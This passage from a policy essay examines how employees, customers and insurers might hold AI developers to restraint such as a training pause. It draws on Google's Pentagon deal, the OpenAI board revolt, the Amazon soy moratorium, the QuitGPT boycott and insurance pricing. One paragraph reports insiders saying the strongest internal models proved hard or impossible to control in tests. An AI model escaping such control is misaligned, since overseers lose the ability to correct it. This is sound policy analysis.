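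Turner chose to petition Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. He collected about 250 colleagues' signatures within a day or two. Dean did not stop the agreement, but he and other Google employees signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its own dispute with the Pentagon. According to a New York Times report that Turner quotes, some Pentagon officials were already wary of relying on Google because it had backed out of Maven after the protest eight years earlier, and the brief made them warier.

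Turner also wrote 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight rules. Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, referred him to senior policy staff, but they never gave him a decision.

In late April, Google signed an agreement that lets the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement's wording against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons is only advisory, and the government can ask Google to adjust the models' safety settings. These networks aren't connected to the internet, so Google's staff can't see how anyone uses the models there. The day before Google signed, more than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, had signed a letter urging the chief executive to refuse classified work. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that the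 number of signatories later reached about a thousand.

Turner left in June. He believes Dean could have stopped the agreement but never threatened to resign over it, reasoning that such a threat would have won at least one binding restriction. Turner acknowledges that this is a guess, and Dean may have pushed harder than outsiders know. Dean left in August, on the same day Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman, according to Fortune (2026). Nothing public connects Dean's departure with the Pentagon. The threat of his resignation was the strongest any Google employee could have made, but he left three months after Google signed, when it could no longer change the terms.

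The agreement stayed in force after more resignations in October, including those of Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher who thought Google's oversight was too weak for military and classified work. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reproduces much of a BBC report in which a current employee described a "pipeline" of people early in their careers who could replace those who left.

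Turner concludes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that society can't rely on ethically motivated people to stand firm, and that it needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation. His experience supports the first claim well, but the second needs more argument, because a company under this much pressure might also have refused to sign binding contracts with its critics.

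### Why staff had less leverage than in 2018

Protest at Google had shrunk. Its parent company had about 85,000 employees in early 2018, and roughly one in 21 signed the Maven letter. By the end of 2025 it had about 190,000, so even a thousand signatures represent only one employee in 190.

Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, blames layoffs for part of this. Google cut 12,000 jobs in 2023, and people who fear for their jobs take fewer risks. This seems right for ordinary engineers, but it explains much less about leading AI researchers, whom rival companies compete to hire. Turner observes that people who leave a top AI lab usually get a huge bonus from the next one.

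She also says that Google learned from Maven to restrict internal discussion, and that it shut down many mailing lists and an internal social network. A researcher at Google DeepMind told the Fortune reporter that many colleagues hadn't heard of the agreement or the letter against it. Google never announced the agreement internally, and Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 at night. But he had found 250 signatories in a day or two, partly by noting who put a heart on his messages in a discussion channel. Staff could still organise within one division, but they found it harder to reach the rest of the company and had less time. In 2018 they had almost three months between the first news reports and the decision on renewal, but in 2026 the company signed a day after they sent the letter.

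Google could also point out that its rivals had accepted similar terms. OpenAI and xAI signed before it did, and on 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies with agreements for classified networks, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes. An engineer who wanted to leave on principle had fewer places to go. But rivals were willing in 2018 too. Palantir took over Maven, and Microsoft won the $10 billion contract that Google passed up. The difference was that refusing had become riskier, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for rejecting such terms and Google had far more government business to lose than in 2018.

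The last explanation is automation. If managers expect AI to do an engineer's job soon, they have less reason to give way when she threatens to leave. Laura Nolan and the anonymous researcher both mention this, but neither offers evidence that it influenced the decision in April. For now, automation may make the few people who direct the research even more valuable.

The drone contest helps to separate these explanations. Google withdrew from it in February and signed the Pentagon agreement in April. In those ten weeks, Google's staff did not become noticeably easier to replace, nor did its internal forums become noticeably more restricted. But the contest was worth at most $100 million and Google could drop out quietly, while refusing the agreement would have meant an open conflict with the government. The comparison is imperfect because an ethics review rather than a protest ended Google's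 part in the contest, and because building a weapon is a clearer case for refusal than selling a general model. Still, it suggests that G had grown at least as much as L had shrunk.

### Two smaller disputes

Google's staff won a concession in November. Some London employees' contracts barred them from criticising Google for life. After Liguori ignored the ban and spoke to the BBC, and colleagues complained to the Washington Post, an executive told UK staff that Google would not enforce it against people who had left. International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) adds that Google has changed the terms for new employees. The old contracts still contain the clause, though, so former employees have only an executive's assurance that Google won't use it.

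OpenAI backed down on a similar point in 2024. It had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice within days of a press report. Modest pressure was enough because both companies were embarrassed and neither gave up any revenue by backing down.

Google can still make leaving unattractive. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* describes contracts that stop some departing staff from joining a competitor for a time. California does not enforce such clauses, but DeepMind is based in London. The clauses weaken an employee's threat to leave, but if she leaves anyway, they also prevent her from speeding up a rival, which is an advantage for anyone who wants the whole industry to slow down.

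The other dispute is over union recognition at Google DeepMind. In May two British unions asked Google to recognise them for about 1,000 staff there, who also wanted the company to restore its old weapons pledge (Fortune 2026). Talks failed, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, for a binding ballot (Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026)). Google said it had acted in good faith throughout. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, expects a vote soon and puts the number of staff at 1,200. The union organisers want a contract that would let employees refuse to work on certain projects for ethical reasons.

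That right would be more useful than another petition because it would let people stop work without losing their jobs. It would also depend partly on the state. British law provides for the ballot, and Stan (2026) reports in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that a new law has given unions a right to enter workplaces. But these are general employment rules, and staff can use them even if nobody threatens a law about military AI or pauses.

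### Which way employees push

The employees discussed so far wanted restraint, but the largest employee revolt in the AI industry sought to reinstate a chief executive. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered to hire him and anyone who followed. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

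Almost all of OpenAI's staff took part, and they had a clear demand and other jobs waiting, all of which Google's protesters later lacked. If the staff had left, little of OpenAI would have remained except its contracts and code.

The OpenAI employees who signed the letter demanding Sam Altman's return also had money at stake. Many held shares, some of which investors were about to buy at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The board had not ordered a pause or said that it dismissed Altman over safety, so it would be unfair to conclude that the employees were revolting against safety. The board's refusal to explain itself angered people who might have sided with it. Some employees signed out of loyalty to Altman, and some perhaps because everyone around them had. But OpenAI had set up that board to put humanity's interests before investors', and its employees showed that they could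 overrule it. A future board that wanted to enforce a pause against a chief executive's wishes would have to expect the same.

Shares give employees a reason to oppose a pause. Suppose an engineer holds $3 million of her company's shares, and a long pause would let a rival overtake the company, lowering its share price by 30%. The pause would cost her $900,000. Once she has sold her shares, a pause would cost her much less, and she could also afford to resign. A stock market listing, which makes shares easier to sell, could therefore make a company's staff more independent, at least those who joined early enough to become rich.

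Three years after the OpenAI revolt, some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing for more restraint. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed that anyone could safely release the strongest internal models, which had proved hard or impossible to control in tests. Some thought researchers would fix this. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models, and several feared that executives would put profit before safety.

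OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and six days later its chief executive announced the six-week delay to pretraining. He may have decided on it before the article appeared, and a change of control in Congress was also coming, so it's hard to say how much the staff's worries contributed.

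Mills' report is good evidence that many insiders are worried, but much weaker evidence that they would act. Her sources were anonymous, and she does not describe a petition or a plan to refuse work. The sources also disagreed about what they wanted. One proposal, to keep the most powerful models for internal use, would address worries about public misuse but not the worry that training itself is dangerous. It would also make outsiders depend even more on employees to find out what the companies had built.

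The employees who object most strongly are also the most likely to leave. Biddle mentions a wave of AI researchers who have quit over fears that AI might turn against humanity. Each departure leaves behind a staff slightly more comfortable with the work, and those who leave can start a competitor. A group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly out of concern about safety.

### What a commitment to enforce a pause would need

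Employees who want to hold their company to a pause commitment would do better to promise to refuse the work than to promise to resign. If the people who carry out large training runs stay in their jobs but decline to start one, they delay it directly. They also keep their access to the evidence, and no rival gains their skills.

Employees would need to say exactly when they would refuse. Google's leaders had promised not to support autonomous weapons, but Turner describes, with some irritation, the argument that an agreement doesn't support such weapons if it merely fails to forbid them. A promise to stop "if the risk becomes unacceptable" would leave even more room for interpretation. Employees would do better to name an event that many of them can check for themselves, such as the start of a pretraining run before outside evaluators have read the full risk report. They could then act without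 first agreeing on whether a model had made research 1.97 or 2 times faster.

Employees are reluctant to refuse work alone. A lawyer or some other outsider could secretly collect signatures on a promise to refuse, which would take effect only once enough people in the right teams had signed. The threshold matters because the company will try to buy people off. Turner imagines retention bonuses of $15 million for senior staff. Suppose ten researchers sign. If the promise binds them only while all ten hold firm, the company can break it with one bonus. If seven are enough, the company has to buy off four people, for $60 million. A lower threshold makes the group harder to break, but leaves each member with fewer allies if the company retaliates.

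Managers could also try to weaken the promise gradually after the first confrontation. Turner designed his proposed review body with this in mind. It could delay a deal by no more than ten days, and Google's leaders could overrule it, but any override would appear in a yearly report to all the company's AI staff. To abolish the body, they would have to give notice and disclose its unresolved findings. A group of employees could ask for similar terms. A company that meant to keep its pause commitment might welcome them, and could include a right to refuse the work in employment contracts. Changing a few thousand contracts would be slower and much more conspicuous than rewriting a safety policy.

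A refusal by one company's staff would not restrain its rivals. If only Anthropic's staff refused to start a training run, OpenAI would gain a few weeks or months, and Anthropic's managers would tell their employees every day that the company was falling behind. Signatories at several companies could agree on the same trigger for refusing and promise not to take jobs at a company that ignored it. That might work among a few American companies, whose researchers often know each other and move between them. It seems unlikely to extend to Chinese developers, whose staff would run much greater risks by joining.

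Automation could make it useless for employees to negotiate terms on refusal late. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply only to models that cross its threshold for automated research. If those models can replace the company's researchers, it could start a training run without the people who had promised to refuse. Researchers have a much better chance of getting terms on refusal into their contracts while the company still needs them to do the work.

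## Customers who refuse to buy

When one company's staff refuse, its rivals can carry on, but a customer can make the same demand of all its suppliers. If only one complies, that supplier gets the business.

Customers apply this pressure through boycotts and purchasing conditions. In a consumer boycott, many people separately stop buying a product because they object to something the company has done. With a purchasing condition, a buyer states in advance, usually in its contracts, what it will not accept from suppliers.

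Boycotts are hard to keep up. Each person gives up something she likes, although her own purchases make no visible difference to the company, and she can't tell whether the others have started buying again. She also has to hear about the offence and still care about it a year later. A purchasing condition is much easier to keep up. A manager adopts it once, and the buyer's staff then apply it as part of their jobs, whether or not they feel strongly about it. If several suppliers can meet the condition, the buyer may give up nothing.

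A few large buyers can also cut a company's sales as much as a mass boycott would. Suppose a food company has sales of $1 billion a year, and the average shopper spends $200 a year on its products. It would take half a million boycotters to cut its sales by a tenth, but a single supermarket chain that buys a tenth of its output could do the same by cancelling its orders.

The two methods can work together, because a supermarket that fears a boycott by its shoppers may impose a condition on its suppliers. The Amazon soy moratorium began this way.

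### How the soy moratorium began

In 2006, nearly a third of the new soy fields in the Brazilian Amazon directly replaced forest. Much of the soy went into animal feed, and that year Greenpeace published a report linking chicken sold in Europe to deforestation. Shoppers knew the companies that sold the chicken, but few had heard of soy traders such as Cargill. McDonald's and other leading European food retailers joined Greenpeace in demanding that the traders stop buying from newly cleared land, according to IEMA's *Soya traders agree to a moratorium on Amazon deforestation following customer pressure* (2006).

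A Greenpeace campaigner described in the Taipei Times (2006) how he and his colleagues met Cargill's executives in May, while activists were shutting down the company's European headquarters. British buyers had already telephoned Cargill to express concern, and he found its bosses ready to negotiate. He had an obvious reason to credit his own campaign, but *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis et al., 2026) also traces the agreement to threats of boycotts and damage to reputations.

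In July 2006, the trade associations for Brazil's soy processors and grain exporters announced a two-year moratorium. Their members bought about 90% of the soy grown in the Amazon. The associations renewed the moratorium every year or two until 2016, when they extended it indefinitely.

The traders promised not to buy or finance soy from Amazon land cleared after July 2006, a cut-off they later moved to July 2008 to match a revision of Brazil's Forest Code. The code lets farmers in the Amazon clear no more than 20% of their land. The pact excluded soy from any land cleared after the cut-off, even if the farmer had cleared it legally, so it was a voluntary restraint by the traders. The farmers had promised nothing, but they lost most of their potential buyers if they cleared more forest for soy.

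### How the traders found violations

A working group of traders, environmental organisations and government agencies ran the system. Each year it mapped soy fields in municipalities with more than 5,000 hectares of the crop and compared them with the government's satellite record of deforestation. It then used a public land registry to identify the farms the fields belonged to, and put the violators on a list.

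Traders had to stop buying from farms that violated Brazil's soy moratorium, and independent auditors reviewed the traders' supplier lists every year, as NewsNation's *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land could spur deforestation* describes. The rule applied to the whole property, so a farmer couldn't sell the traders soy from his old fields while selling soy from newly cleared land to someone else.

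Soy farmers mostly stopped clearing forest. By the 2018/19 season, less than 2% of the Amazon's soy area was in breach of the pact. Yet the area planted with soy more than tripled during the pact, because farmers could expand onto between 9.7 and 15 million hectares that had been cleared before 2008, much of it cattle pasture. The restraint was therefore fairly cheap for farmers and traders, who still had plenty of soy to sell and buy.

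### How much forest it saved

Deforestation was already falling before 2006, partly because the government had started to enforce its laws more strictly, so the decline after 2006 was not all due to the moratorium. Robert Heilmayr and colleagues (2020) tried to isolate the moratorium's effect with a triple-differences method.

They measured how the deforestation rate changed after 2006 in Amazon forest suitable for growing soy. Because soy prices might have caused some of that change, they compared it with the change on soy-suitable land in the neighbouring Cerrado, a savanna region where farmers faced similar prices but the pact didn't apply. The rate fell by 0.70 percentage points a year more in the Amazon.

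But the government might also have been stricter in the Amazon than in the Cerrado. To allow for this, the study made the same comparison on land unsuitable for soy, where stricter enforcement would have an effect but the pact should not. There the rate fell by only 0.13 points more in the Amazon. Subtracting 0.13 from 0.70 leaves 0.57 points as a rough estimate of the pact's effect. The study's full model, which uses all the land at once, gives 0.66 points, with a margin of error of 0.32.

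On that estimate, the moratorium prevented 18,000 square kilometres of deforestation in its first decade, give or take 9,000. That is 35% less deforestation on soy-suitable land than there would have been without it.

Heilmayr and colleagues also compared places where violations were easy to detect with places where they weren't.

| Where the pact applied | Estimated change in the yearly deforestation rate |
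|---|---|
| Neither monitored by the working group nor in the land registry | −0.16 points (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Monitored only | −1.14 points |
| In the registry only | −1.15 points |
| Both | −1.53 points |

A farmer who cleared forest risked losing the same buyers everywhere, but farmers seem to have changed their behaviour only where somebody was likely to notice. In the condition p × L > G, a large loss (L) had almost no effect where the chance of detection (p) was low. Some of the difference may be because farmers who meant to comply anyway were more likely to register. But registration had no detectable effect where the pact didn't apply, so registering was not enough by itself.

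For most of this system, the traders relied on public satellite data and a public registry. Heilmayr and colleagues consider both essential to the pact's success.

### Complaints that violators slipped through

The system had gaps because the working group ignored clearings smaller than 25 hectares and municipalities with little soy. The pact also covered only land planted with soy, so a farmer could cut down forest for cattle and keep selling soy from his older fields. *Reviver a Moratória da Soja* (De Oliveira, Fearnside and Börner, 2026) argues that Brazil should have closed the loopholes instead of ending the agreement.

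Heilmayr and colleagues looked for signs that farmers had exploited these gaps. They found no relative increase in deforestation in unmonitored parts of the Amazon and no significant increase in clearing for other purposes on soy farms. They could not rule out that the pact had pushed some deforestation into more distant regions. Rausch and colleagues acknowledge evidence that some may have moved to places such as the Cerrado.

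Farming groups went further and denied that the pact had reduced deforestation at all. They submitted a study to Brazil's Supreme Court that reached this conclusion, though experts told Repórter Brasil (2026) that its methods were flawed. The triple-differences estimate seems more convincing because it directly addresses the most obvious alternative explanations.

### Why the traders left

Soy farmers objected that foreign companies were forbidding what Brazilian law allowed. They and their political allies attacked the pact in three ways.

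Farmers in Mato Grosso, the largest soy-producing state, sued for more than R$1 billion in compensation, according to Bouças (2026) in *End of soy moratorium could add 1.4m hectares to Amazon deforestation*. Opponents of the moratorium also complained that the traders were operating a cartel, since they had agreed among themselves whose soy to refuse. In 2025 Brazil's antitrust agency ordered the traders to suspend the pact while it investigated. But that November, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court (STF) froze all lawsuits and administrative cases over the moratorium in *ADI 7774 TPI / MT* (2025).

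Opponents of the moratorium finally succeeded with a tax law. From 1 January 2026, Mato Grosso withdrew tax benefits from companies with environmental standards stricter than the law required. ABC News' *Brazilian state law overturns soy moratorium that helped curb Amazon deforestation* put the benefits at $308 million a year. On 5 January the processors' association, Abiove, announced that it was leaving the moratorium, and Bunge, Cargill and Amaggi gave up their commitments too, according to Brasil de Fato (2026). Abiove said that individual companies could stay in and forgo the tax benefits. By July, none was still listed as a signatory, according to Mongabay (2026).

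The lawsuits and the antitrust case were already on hold when the traders left, which suggests that the tax law was decisive. Reuters' *Major Brazilian grain traders quit Amazon conservation pact* also calls the tax change a key factor.

Mato Grosso harvests roughly 50 million tonnes of soybeans a year, so the $308 million is about $6 a tonne, or between 1% and 2% of the price. Customers who wanted the pact to continue could in principle have paid the difference. But a trader that stayed in would have lost the benefit on all its soy, including what it sold to customers who didn't care about the pact. If 15% of its sales went to customers who did care, those customers would have had to pay about $40 a tonne extra to cover the whole loss. China buys more Brazilian soy than any other country, but the pressure for the moratorium had come mostly from Europe.

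In August 2026 the Supreme Court ruled the moratorium constitutional and ordered an end to the cases against it, but let states deny tax incentives and land to participating companies. Macia (2026), in *STF valida moratória da soja, mas mantém restrições*, quotes Justice Flávio Dino's reasoning that companies may buy soy from whomever they like, and that governments needn't subordinate their policies to what companies want. The court's president disagreed with the second part because he thought a state should not use its tax system to punish companies for being more protective.

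The Supreme Court ruling seems unlikely to bring back the Amazon soy moratorium. Abiove referred to the pact in the past tense, and Mato Grosso's soy producers promised to fight any replacement (Sá Pessoa, 2026, *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy moratorium*).

### The forecast without the pact

In *Science* in July 2026, Rausch and colleagues projected that the end of the moratorium would cause an extra 1.4 million hectares (±0.67 million) of deforestation by 2036, equal to about 17% of the area cleared across the Brazilian Amazon in the past decade.

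The projection relies on the earlier estimate of the pact's effect, so any error in that estimate carries over. Two co-authors also have an interest in the subject, since one works for Greenpeace and the other for WWF-Brazil. Both organizations belonged to the working group and took part in the court case.

The national soybean producers' association replied that deforestation alerts had fallen by 37.5% between August 2025 and May 2026, while the pact was collapsing. The decline is a good reason not to treat the forecast as fact, but it isn't strong evidence that the forecast is wrong. The traders had been gone for only five of those months, and a farmer who decides to clear forest for soy needs longer than that. Government enforcement and other factors also affect the total. The forecast is of how much more deforestation there will be than there would have been with the pact, so it could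 be right even if deforestation keeps falling.

Most of the traders still have their own commitments to reduce deforestation, but Rausch and colleagues expect these to work less well than a rule for the whole sector. Farmers with recently cleared land can sell to whichever company is least strict, and a company can send its deforestation-free soy to customers who ask for it and the rest to others.

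### What the soy case says about legislative threats

The soy moratorium is better evidence against the common view than Google's weapons pledge, because it covered nearly a whole industry and lasted for more than 19 years. Accounts of its origin mention boycotts and worried retailers, not a bill the traders hoped to prevent. From 2019 to 2022, members of President Jair Bolsonaro's government joined soy farmers in criticising the pact, and the government tried to weaken the Forest Code. No trader could have expected that government to ban the purchase of legally grown soy, yet the traders stayed in the pact.

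The restraint still depended partly on existing law. Most of the clearing after 2008 was illegal under the Forest Code, so much of the soy the traders refused had been grown on illegally cleared land. Rausch and colleagues estimate that farmers had legally cleared only about 739,000 hectares of soy-suitable land since 2008. The purely voluntary part of the restraint was therefore smaller than it looks. The pact also needed the government's satellites and registry. It shows that buyers can sustain a restraint without a threat of new legislation, but not that they could have done so without a capable state.

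The soy moratorium's collapse doesn't fit the common view very well either. The moratorium had survived for years without a legislative threat. It failed when lawmakers in Mato Grosso made holding back cost more than the customers behind the pact were prepared to cover, and they didn't have to order anyone to buy the soy to do it.

The comparison with an AI pause is weakest on what restraint costs the producer. Soy farmers could expand onto old pasture, and soy grown there is as good as soy from newly cleared land. An AI developer that pauses can keep selling the models it has already trained, but they soon look worse than its rivals' new ones.

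### The boycott of ChatGPT

The largest consumer protest against an AI company so far was about military work. On 27 February 2026, Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon its models without explicit bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration said it would label the company a supply-chain risk (Fortune, 2026). Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly supported Anthropic's position earlier that week.

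A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to stop using ChatGPT and, according to Euronews (2026), accused OpenAI of putting profit before public safety. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* (Ekpotu, 2026) reports that on 28 February Americans uninstalled the app at almost four times the previous day's rate. Anthropic's Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store charts for the first time.

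The organisers soon counted more than 2.5 million participants. The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* explains that the count combined website pledges, social media shares and app usage data, so it probably included many people who never left. ChatGPT had more than 900 million users, so the boycott would have removed about one in 360 even if every participant had left. Many users don't pay. If one boycotter in 20 had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would have lost about $30 million a year, which is very little for a company of its size.

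OpenAI still reacted within days. Altman wrote in an internal memo that the company "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy" (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). On 2 March, OpenAI published new terms in an update to *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

The original contract barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The new terms prohibit intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data the government buys, such as phone location records. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a separate agreement.

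The terms on weapons stayed the same. The contract bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI argues that its models can't power such weapons because they run in the cloud, not on the weapon. It adds that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when OpenAI signed, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by changing its own rules. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, called the new surveillance language a significant improvement but pointed out that it did not address autonomous weapons.

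Outsiders also can't tell whether the Pentagon keeps to the terms. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* had argued that OpenAI's original description of its protections was misleading at best, and The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI offered no proof of its claims. OpenAI says that its own engineers and software can check for violations and that it could end the contract if it found one. A customer who returned to ChatGPT because of the new terms would have to trust OpenAI on this.

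It is hard to say how much the boycott contributed. Many OpenAI employees had signed an open letter in support of Anthropic, and one OpenAI researcher wrote publicly that he did not think the deal "was worth it". A company can replace a few thousand subscribers more easily than a few good researchers, so pressure from staff may have mattered more than the boycott. OpenAI also gave up very little. It said the Pentagon already regarded mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans to use the models for it. OpenAI kept the contract, and Google signed a similar one in April.

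### Whether customers would support a pause

The ChatGPT boycott was unusually easy to join. Someone who objected to OpenAI's deal could switch to Claude in a few minutes and get a product about as good from a company that had just refused the same terms. But if one AI developer pauses and another doesn't, a customer who wants developers to pause has to choose the first company's older product over the second's newer one.

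Most successful purchasing conditions concern how a supplier makes something. When supermarkets asked for chicken fed on different soy, their shoppers could still buy chicken. But a pause holds back the product customers want. Suppose a law firm employs 200 people, and a rival developer's new model would save each of them two more hours a week than the paused developer's model. If an hour is worth $100, staying with the paused developer costs the firm $40,000 a week. In return, the firm gets a reduction in the risk of catastrophe that is too small to notice, and its competitors get the same reduction without paying.

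But customers may tolerate a short pause well. Many companies dislike replacing a model they have already tested, and a six-week delay in training doesn't make the current one worse. They lose something only when a competitor releases a better model, which may be a few months later. Customers also have selfish reasons to want some safeguards. A bank doesn't want a model that leaks its records or breaks into another company's systems, so it might welcome a delay to fix those problems.

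This gives customers a motive to support delays in releasing unsafe products, but not necessarily pauses in training. If the danger comes from training a model or from the developer's internal use of it, a bank that doesn't use the model has no more reason to worry than anyone else.

### What large buyers could require

No large buyer seems to have required an AI developer to pause, but such a condition wouldn't be difficult to write. A corporate customer could require the developer to publish the circumstances in which it would pause, and to have an independent auditor confirm before each large training run that they had not arisen. If the auditor refused to confirm this, or the developer started a run without asking, the customer could stop paying at once.

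The soy moratorium suggests that a buyer's safety condition should cover everything an AI developer does. A farm that breached the moratorium lost its buyers for the whole crop, and a developer that breaches the condition should likewise lose the whole contract. If a bank required only that the model it buys meet a safety standard, the developer could supply a compliant model to the bank and train a more dangerous one for everyone else.

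Buyers would also need an independent way to monitor developers, comparable to the satellites that monitored the Amazon. Given the deforestation rates in the table above, it would be risky to put a clause about pausing in a contract and rely on the developer to report on itself. Brazil's traders could consult a public record of every sizeable clearing in the Amazon, but no public record shows who is training which model. Buyers would probably have to share the cost of auditors, since few could afford to inspect several developers properly.

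Another difficulty is that no small group buys most of what AI developers sell. Five traders handled most of Brazil's soy, whereas AI developers have millions of subscribers and many business customers. One large bank could threaten only a small part of a developer's revenue. The big cloud companies are most like the traders, because many businesses get their models through them. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft all refused to offer models from developers that had broken a pause commitment, those developers would lose a valuable route to customers, though they could still sell directly. But the cloud companies have the same conflicts of interest here as when they rent out computing power, and an antitrust agency might treat their agreement as a cartel, a risk the soy traders also ran.

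Governments are the other customers that might refuse to buy. A government could make a pause commitment a condition of its contracts without passing a new law, and the condition could bind foreign developers that wanted its business. It could also require developers to show it evidence they would never show a bank.

In its dispute with Anthropic, the American government used its buying power against restraint. According to Transformer, the Pentagon demanded that all military contractors stop working with Anthropic, so the company stood to lose private customers as well as government ones. Mato Grosso's tax law similarly made restraint in one part of a company's business costly to the whole company. A future administration could reverse the Pentagon's policy, but a developer deciding whether to pause would have to consider that a later one might restore it.

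Buyers who can't threaten a large enough loss to deter a breach could make pausing cheaper instead. A company could sign a contract promising to stay with its AI supplier for six months, for example, if the supplier paused for reasons that an auditor had confirmed. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year from business customers and would lose a fifth of them to rivals during a long pause, costing it $2 billion a year. If half of its customers had signed such contracts, and would otherwise have been as likely to leave as the rest, it would lose half as much while the contracts lasted. The buyers would probably want a discount for waiting. They wouldn't need to monitor any rival or coordinate with each other, and they would keep a product that already worked.

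## Insurers who price or refuse the risk

Customers usually want a developer's next model as soon as possible. The developer's insurer has less reason to hurry, because it may have to pay if the release goes badly but gets no share of the profits if it goes well.

An insurer can restrain a client in four ways. It can vary the premium (the price of cover) so that careful clients pay less. It can put conditions in the policy, such as a rule that two people must approve any large payment, and reject a claim if the client broke them. It can inspect the client, both before it sells the policy and afterwards. Or it can refuse cover altogether. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that some insurers also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, which sells AI insurance, though he says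 it did not fund the article.)

### When a discount makes a precaution pay

Suppose a company uses AI agents to make payments, and each year there is a 2% chance of an error that costs other people $50 million. (All figures in this example are invented.) Its insurer expects to pay out $1 million a year and charges $1.3 million, which also covers the insurer's costs and profit. A monitoring system that costs $400,000 a year would halve the chance of an error. The insurer's expected payout would fall by $500,000, so it could cut the premium by that much, and the company would save $100,000 a year after paying for the system.

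Without the discount, the company would spend $400,000 on monitoring and get nothing back, because the insurer pays for errors anyway. People take less care once somebody else bears the loss, which economists call moral hazard. A rich company with no insurance would have bought the monitoring system to protect its own money. If that company were insured, the discount would only restore the incentive that the insurance took away.

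Insurance adds more incentive for caution when the client couldn't pay for the harm. A company worth only $10 million can lose no more than that, so halving the chance of an error cuts its expected loss by just $100,000 a year. If it is uninsured, it won't spend $400,000 on monitoring. An insurer that would have to pay the full $50 million can still offer the $500,000 discount. Trout also thinks insurers can correct for overconfident founders, who may greatly underestimate the chance of an accident.

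Insurance can hold restraint in place only if the company needs cover. Otherwise the company would skip the premium and declare bankruptcy after an accident. A law, lender or customer might require it to insure. The insurer also has to measure the risk well enough to tell a monitored system from an unmonitored one. The victims have to be able to make the company pay. If they can't, the insurer expects no claims and has no reason to offer a discount.

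Fire insurers don't depend on liability law, because they pay for damage to the client's own building. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), fire insurance underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. The association still drafts many of the codes that American states and cities adopt. But an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people outside the company, who would need a court to make the developer pay. Insurers can therefore restrain a developer when nobody is threatening new legislation, but only if liability law is in place.

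### Fuel tanks and computer networks

Some of the best evidence that insurers can reduce harm comes from petrol stations. American law requires most owners of underground fuel tanks to show they can pay to clean up a leak. Many states set up public funds to cover cleanup costs, and these funds generally charged no more for old tanks than for new ones. When Michigan ended its fund in the 1990s, owners turned to private insurers, who charged more for tanks that were likely to leak.

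Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, used 14 years of records from individual sites to estimate that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20%. This prevented over 3,000 leaks in eight years and avoided more than $400 million in cleanup costs and environmental harm. Owners had closed or replaced bad tanks before they leaked. All three conditions held here: owners needed cover, an insurer could easily find out a tank's age and type, and the law made owners pay for leaks.

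Inspection can change behaviour too. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied an American car insurer that offered drivers a chance at a discount if they let it track their driving for a while. Those who agreed were already safer drivers, and they became about 30% safer while the insurer monitored them.

Insurers seem to have done much less for computer security. In a 2025 study summarised by CSIS, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurers had largely failed to regulate their clients. Insurers competed by lowering prices and broadening cover. They asked for few precautions and enforced them inconsistently. They also reimbursed clients who paid ransoms to hackers, which arguably helped finance more attacks.

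CSIS blames the lack of any good way for insurers to assess a client's security. It also claims that insurers' requirements largely determined companies' cybersecurity practices. Both could be true if companies bought what insurers asked about in their questionnaires without becoming much harder to attack.

Insuring AI is more like insuring computer security than insuring fuel tanks. An insurer can't judge a model's risk by its age, and the developer may change the model several times before the policy comes up for renewal.

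### How nuclear operators are insured

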